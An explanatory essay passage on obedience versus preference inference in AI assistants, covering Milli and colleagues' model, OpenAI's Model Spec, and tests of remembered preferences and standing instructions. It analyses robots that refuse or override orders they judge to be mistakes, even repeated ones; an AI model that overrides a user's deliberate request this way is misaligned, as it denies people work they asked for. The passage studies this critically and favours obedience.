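Even when a user states what she wants, an assistant can either do what she says or do what it infers she wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the two mathematically. In its model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. Her preferences are weights on the features of each action, as in the reward models fitted to one person. She knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and her mistakes follow the exponential rule described earlier.

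An obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot treats the orders as evidence, estimates the person's weights and does whatever is best under that estimate. Its advantage is

autonomy advantage = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the ordered action

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot uses the average of the possible weights, given the orders so far, its advantage over blind obedience is never negative. The advantage is zero if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the robot gains by sometimes disobeying. If someone has ordered museums on nine trips and a car park on the tenth, the tenth order was probably a slip. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by inferring her preferences, though it also takes longer to learn them.

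The guarantee holds on average over the preferences in the robot's prior, assuming the prior is right, so it doesn't protect each person. The policy that is best on average can overrule the few people who meant what they said, as in the earlier example of shipyard clicks that were mostly slips. A robot following such a policy may refuse a newcomer's first order if few people would want the result.

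Milli and colleagues also analyse a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of preference weights that makes a person's orders most probable, regardless of how common those weights are. If the size of the weights is limited, this robot carries out a first order whenever some set of preferences, even an atypical one, would make that order the best choice. No other robot that infers preferences is more obedient to a first order.

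A robot that leaves out some of the features a user cares about can serve her worse than one that simply obeys. Suppose the robot rates places only on fame and comfort, and a container park scores −1 on both, the shipyard 0 on both and the art museum 1 on both. The museum has the highest value if the user's two weights add up to more than zero, and the container park does if they add up to less. No weights put the shipyard ahead of both, so the robot will treat an order for the shipyard as a mistake however often the user repeats it.

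In Milli and colleagues' analysis, robots whose models of people lacked features disobeyed too often, while robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than blindly obedient ones. The researchers therefore recommend erring toward including too many features. They also suggest that a maximum likelihood robot should obey if it is about to refuse a first order, because it should carry out nearly all first orders and a refusal probably means its model is missing a feature.

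Language models can put almost any goal into words, so they are more likely to miss an unusual goal because they assign it a low prior probability than because they can't represent it. People rarely type a request by mistake. But even if only one request in a thousand were a mistake, and one user in a thousand had a particular goal, an assistant that applied its prior strictly would give only even odds that a user who asked for help with that goal actually had it.

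### What developers tell their models

Milli and colleagues conclude that systems should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are imperfect. OpenAI puts more trust in inference. The October 2026 *Model Spec* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

According to thezvi, it also tells models to cover several readings of an ambiguous request if they can, and to consult the user if she might not endorse her request on reflection or if an opportunity has come up that she might want. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gave the example of an assistant that deletes every file when the user asks it to clean up a desktop. It told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

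For a user with unusual preferences, an assistant that checks what she meant is safer than one that silently reinterprets her request, because she can just confirm it. But the assistant has to predict whether she would endorse the request on reflection, and a rare request is more likely to look like one she will regret. A user who likes to visit shipyards may therefore have to confirm this on every trip, while a user who likes museums is not asked.

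The update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae, OpenAI reasoned that the form of an answer should suit each user's language, culture and needs, judged from the user's comments and context. OpenAI is stricter about opinions. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it predicts the user would like it.

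According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, while the *Model Spec* sets out principles and rules of action. A character-based approach presumably leaves more of the choice between asking and guessing to the model's judgement. In Song and colleagues' tests, though, the larger models of both companies tended to state their assumptions, so the two approaches didn't produce an obvious difference.

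OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the updated document. When OpenAI tested compliance with an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That score also covers things like honesty and sensitive situations, so it doesn't show how well the models interpret requests.

### Remembering a stated preference

An assistant with a memory could spare the shipyard user from explaining what she wants before every trip. The updated *Model Spec* has a new section on memory and personalisation. According to Infobae, the section instructs models to use both proportionately and to respect the user's privacy and control. A stored preference helps only if the assistant applies it later, which the results here don't test because they cover only single conversations.

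Among the older models that Tsaknakis and colleagues tested, the most frequent errors were neglecting, contradicting or only partly applying a preference the assistant had already discovered. The newer models in Song and colleagues' study used facts about the user to shape their answers in 96 percent of the runs where such facts were available. But when a requirement should have carried over between outputs, they kept it in some and dropped or altered it in others 27 percent of the time. For example, the user who wanted a shipyard in her itinerary might get it in the first version, but find it missing after she asks for a later lunch.

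Song and colleagues also tested standing instructions on two open models from Google's Gemma 4 family. For each of 23 habits, they told the model at the start to adopt the behaviour it showed least often. This resembles storing an atypical preference, because the user wants something the model rarely does by default. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred.

| Instruction | Gemma 4 31B, before | After | Gemma 4 12B, before | After |
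|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use emoji or ornaments throughout | 17% | 98% | 3% | 97% |
| Ask questions before and after the first answer | 6% | 53% | 6% | 62% |
| Offer at least four options without choosing | 0.4% | 29% | 0.3% | 33% |
| Follow an explicit plan throughout | 4% | 8% | 4% | 31% |
| Cite sources throughout | 4% | 7% | 3% | 9% |
| Average of all 23 instructions | 3.6% | 23.0% | 3.3% | 21.5% |

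Some instructions can't apply to every task, so even a perfectly compliant model would not reach 100 percent on all of them. The large differences between instructions are more informative. The models were easier to prompt into using emoji than into giving sources, which fits Gârbacea's claim that prompts change surface behaviour more easily than deeper behaviour. One exception was an instruction to wander off the requested topic, which worked in nearly every run. A user who distrusts an assistant's guesses can tell it to ask more questions, and these two models would then ask them before and after the first answer a little over half the time.

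An assistant can also remember a preference but apply it on the wrong occasion. DeepSeek-R1 did this in most of its worst errors on preferences that depend on circumstances. A stored note should therefore include the circumstances, for example that the user wants to visit working shipyards when she travels alone. She could correct the note if the assistant showed it to her.
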